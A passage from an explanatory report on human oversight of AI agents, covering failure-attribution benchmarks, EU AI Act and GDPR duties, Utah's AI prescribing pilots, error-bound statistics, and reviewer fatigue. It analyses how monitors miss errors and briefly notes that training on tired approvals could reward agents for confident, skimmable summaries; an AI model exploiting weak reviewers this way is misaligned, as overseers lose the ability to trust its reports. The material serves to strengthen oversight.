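| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
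| Reading the whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Repeatedly halving the record | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the method. Reading the whole record finds the step that caused the failure 18% of the time on one benchmark and 70% on the other. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by adding an error to a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels very reliable, but a planted error is probably easier to find than the mistakes agents make by themselves. The original benchmark has natural mistakes, but *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that they came from systems built on GPT-4o, a much older model.

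Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested on the Who&When dataset was markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent.

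Both benchmarks begin with runs that have already failed, so they don't test whether software can notice a failure. *CatchBench* (2026) notes this limit for Who&When Pro. Both also assume that an agent was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected its own set of 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure, so a method that always names an agent would get those 12 wrong.

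Current methods are good enough to help with debugging. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than without them. A wrong diagnosis during debugging wastes some effort, but a council deciding which supplier should compensate the tenant needs more certainty. A method with 72% accuracy would name the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

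Even a perfect method would identify only the cause. It could trace the tenant's problem to the income reader, but it couldn't establish whether the council should have checked the figure or who owes her an explanation.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Developers must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

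Having a person click "approve" doesn't meet these requirements if she can't see the payslip or reject the agent's proposal. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article mentions time directly, although an officer with 63 seconds per case could hardly monitor the system properly.

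Under Article 14, oversight should also match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Baum and colleagues think setting an agent's rules in advance and inspecting its behaviour afterwards can count as effective oversight, so the law wouldn't necessarily require someone to approve every action. Whether that is enough would depend on the case.

These rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight duties didn't change for the listed uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic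 than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore have no official standard on human oversight that they could follow to be presumed compliant by regulators.

The council might also have a developer's duties, for example if it bought a general office agent and set it to stop benefit payments. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation takes on these duties if it repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use. Safin and Balta's document classifier, by contrast, would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents as an example of a narrow task that normally isn't high-risk.

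Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing housing benefit would almost certainly qualify. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

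The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on an exception.

Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so an officer who always follows the agent's proposal would not be enough. If the agent escalates only the cases it is unsure about, nobody reviews the others, and Article 22 can still apply to them.

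Delegation can bring the supplier under the same rule. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily when deciding whether to offer a loan. By that reasoning, a company whose sub-agent scores benefit claims could have duties to the tenant, even though the council's orchestrator stops her payments.

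## Relaxing oversight and noticing when to restore it

An organisation that starts by having a person approve everything an agent does will usually want to stop requiring this at some point. It then has to decide how much good work the agent must do first, and what would make it bring the person back.

In October 2026, the US state of Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages that relax physician oversight as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly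 sample.

The first stage is a checkpoint, where the physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, the physician can still find one but can no longer stop it. Giving up that control is reasonable for acne because the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't treat severe cases.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. All parties have to sign any change to that protocol, so the company can't relax its own oversight early. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

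### What a run of correct cases shows

If an agent makes independent errors at a rate p, the chance that n cases contain none is (1 − p)^n. For 100 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%. An agent with an error rate above 3% is therefore unlikely to produce 100 correct prescriptions in a row, and statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this bound.

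| Cases in a row without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if the first stage had no errors, the true rate could be as high as three wrong prescriptions per 100 patients. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

Checking a sample gives weaker evidence in any one week than checking everything. If a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and 2% of the system's prescriptions are wrong, the sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, so more than a third of weekly samples would contain none. Over four weeks the chance of at least one error rises to 98%, but by then many patients may have received prescriptions that nobody checked.

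Requiring a perfect record may also be unrealistic. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Even at exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. Some disagreements will be between two reasonable treatments, so someone has to decide in advance which disagreements count as errors.

Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, has a pass mark instead. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which allows at most four disagreements, before the company can move to reviews after the fact. A system that physicians disagreed with 1% of the time would have about an 11% chance of failing this test, and one they disagreed with 3% of the time would have about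 a 13% chance of passing.

### How Utah tightened an earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, involves riskier drugs but a narrower decision, since the system only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5–10% each month. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks.

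The state has since changed the first threshold. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250. Advancing also requires the office's approval.

The change makes a large difference for uncommon drugs. Doctronic's list had about 190 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners. If only 12 of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, and all 12 had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would have been 22%. With 250 correct blood thinner prescriptions, the bound would be 1.2%. Under the original rule, a good record on common, low-risk drugs could have ended advance review of rarer, more dangerous ones.

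After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that no disagreement between the system and its physicians had carried more than minor-to-moderate risk.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board were still worried and signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports.

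Utah kept the pilot going but proposed tighter rules in its Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). These included removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, which the office later confirmed it had done. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the system would ask about signs of bleeding and refer any patient who reported one to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days.

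These proposals came from clinicians' judgement about what could go wrong, since the pilot had produced no serious incidents. For drugs that can kill, relying on that judgement is better than waiting for an error to appear in a sample.

### Why the bounds can be too low

The upper bounds assume that the physician notices every error. If reviewers catch only a share c of errors, the true upper bound is the calculated one divided by c. With a catch rate of 50%, 100 apparently correct cases give an upper bound of about 6% instead of 3%. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the upper bound would be about 22%. Missed errors also make the weekly sample of 50 cases less likely to reveal a problem. With a 2% error rate and a reviewer who misses half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one drops from 64% to about 40%.

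Even a careful physician may lack the information to spot a mistake. Doctronic checks the patient's pharmacy dispensing record, which doesn't reliably include laboratory results. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, a physician working from the same record could approve the same unsafe renewal as the system. The Utah office considered requiring access to full medical records but recommended only encouraging it, partly because a requirement could exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

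Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the first five months of data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. These reviewers' judgements may still be right, but outside reviewers would make the agreement rate more convincing.

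Updates to the model cause a different problem, because 500 correct cases are evidence only about the version that handled them. If a new version gets its first 20 cases right, those 20 alone leave an upper bound of 14% on its error rate. The company can reduce the uncertainty by running the new version on old cases and having a physician examine every changed decision, but it still won't know how the new version handles kinds of patients missing from the old cases.

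The mix of patients can also change. People who volunteer early for an AI prescription may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later, and the Utah office acknowledges that it doesn't know which kinds of patients choose to use Doctronic.

### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Utah follows a rule when it relaxes oversight, but most people who use agents relax it out of habit. Anthropic's study of Claude Code followed users who signed up after 19 September 2025. As they gained experience, they used full automatic approval about twice as often, but they also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping.

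The longest runs got longer too. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, so the growth was in unusually long jobs. According to the summary in AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it. This ratio may hold only for the hardest tasks.

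Run lengths grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. But even if an agent can work for longer, its users may not catch its mistakes.

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to experienced users who stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. That may well be true, but interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention, because users who turn on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action they could previously have refused.

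Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because turns can differ in length. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and their turns average 5 actions, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and their turns average 15 actions, they interrupt only 0.6 times per 100 actions. These turn lengths are hypothetical, but they show how the published rate could rise while supervision of each action fell.

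Among Anthropic's engineers, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, according to the technology blog gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The agent probably needed less help, but interventions would also have fallen if the engineers had noticed fewer mistakes, and these figures don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

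Users have kept relaxing oversight since then, and by June 2026 most had at some point switched off at least some permission prompts. Anthropic later found that flagged sessions in auto mode contained less serious harm than those with manual approval. In auto mode a classifier does the checking instead of the user, so this finding isn't evidence that people can safely stop checking.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

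Restoring oversight requires people who can still do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents erodes the attention and skill that oversight depends on. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as the machine does more, but they are still expected to take over in the rare cases that are hardest.

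Users' attention to an agent's work declines first. An agent produces more text and actions than its user can follow, and most of its requests are routine, so people start approving them quickly and out of habit. They then find it hard to switch to careful thinking when an unusual request appears. Over a longer period, people who hand over a task also get fewer chances to practise it, and newcomers may never learn it.

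Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect how an agent is trained. If a developer treats every approval as a sign of success, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Future users would then find it even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is uneven. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged.

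This evidence supports a loss of attention better than a lasting loss of skill. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell within a session, which also fits a loss of attention, but writing an essay is different from reviewing an agent. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study and call for more research.

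One programmer in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty", and others had reduced their oversight without noticing at the time. But participants also said that they checked important work more closely than unimportant work, which is sensible and not a sign of decline.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they unfold. This shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed more silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing some of their results.

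The case for fewer interventions is that each routine approval uses up attention and rarely catches anything. The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings, offers some support. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before review, and automating checks that need no judgement.

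Intervening less often saves people's attention but also gives them less practice. A physician who once treated acne every day and now checks a few AI prescriptions a week could slowly lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Physicians who still treat their own patients would get this practice anyway, unlike a clerk whose whole job has become approving an agent's work.

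Reviewers can also practise during the review by recording their own decision before they see the agent's. In Utah, a physician could choose a treatment based on the patient's photographs and history, then compare it with the system's choice. This takes longer than approving a proposal, but the agreement rate would be more informative because the system's answer couldn't influence the physician's.

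### When to tighten again

Teams that review a sample of an agent's work need a rule for how many errors should trigger tighter oversight. Suppose an agent normally gets 0.5% of cases wrong, and a reviewer who catches every error checks 50 cases a week. Tightening oversight after any single error would cause a false alarm in 22% of weeks. Waiting for two errors in the same week cuts this to under 3%. If the error rate then rose to 5%, the two-error rule would detect the rise in 72% of weeks, or in only 36% if the reviewer missed half of the errors. A single error that could seriously injure someone should be enough to tighten oversight.

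Events such as a model update, a new tool or a new kind of case justify closer review before any error appears. Complaints are also useful, because they come from people outside the review process. Doctronic's second stage tracks how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, which could reveal a problem its own reviewers missed.

The reviewers themselves also need watching. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs, but most of them could have an innocent explanation:

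| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get faster, but the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have stopped reading | They have learned where to look |
| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers approve out of habit | The screen highlights the difficult part |
| Reviewers reject fewer proposals | They go along with the agent | The agent has improved |
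| Reviewers request less evidence when the stakes are high | They have stopped investigating | The agent now supplies the evidence unasked |
| The agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim | Training has rewarded careless approval | Someone changed the agent's instructions |

Planted errors help show whether a falling rejection rate means that the agent has improved or that reviewers have become less careful. If reviewers rejected 6% of proposals in January and 2% in June, but caught 16 of 20 planted errors in both months, the agent has probably improved. If they caught only 6 of 20 in June, they have become less careful, and the low rejection rate is no reason to relax oversight further.

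The same test gives a better estimate of the agent's error rate. If physicians find 6 errors in 500 prescriptions and catch 15 of 20 planted ones, the real number of errors is probably nearer 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8. But 20 planted errors give only a rough catch rate, plausibly anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the real number could easily be from 7 to 12.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure if managers use it to judge them. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers who expect punishment may protect themselves by rejecting anything that looks unusual, which would catch more of the planted errors but also block more good work.

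Tighter oversight can apply to only part of what an agent does. If Doctronic's system began making mistakes with blood thinners, Utah could require advance approval for that group again without changing its oversight of vitamins.
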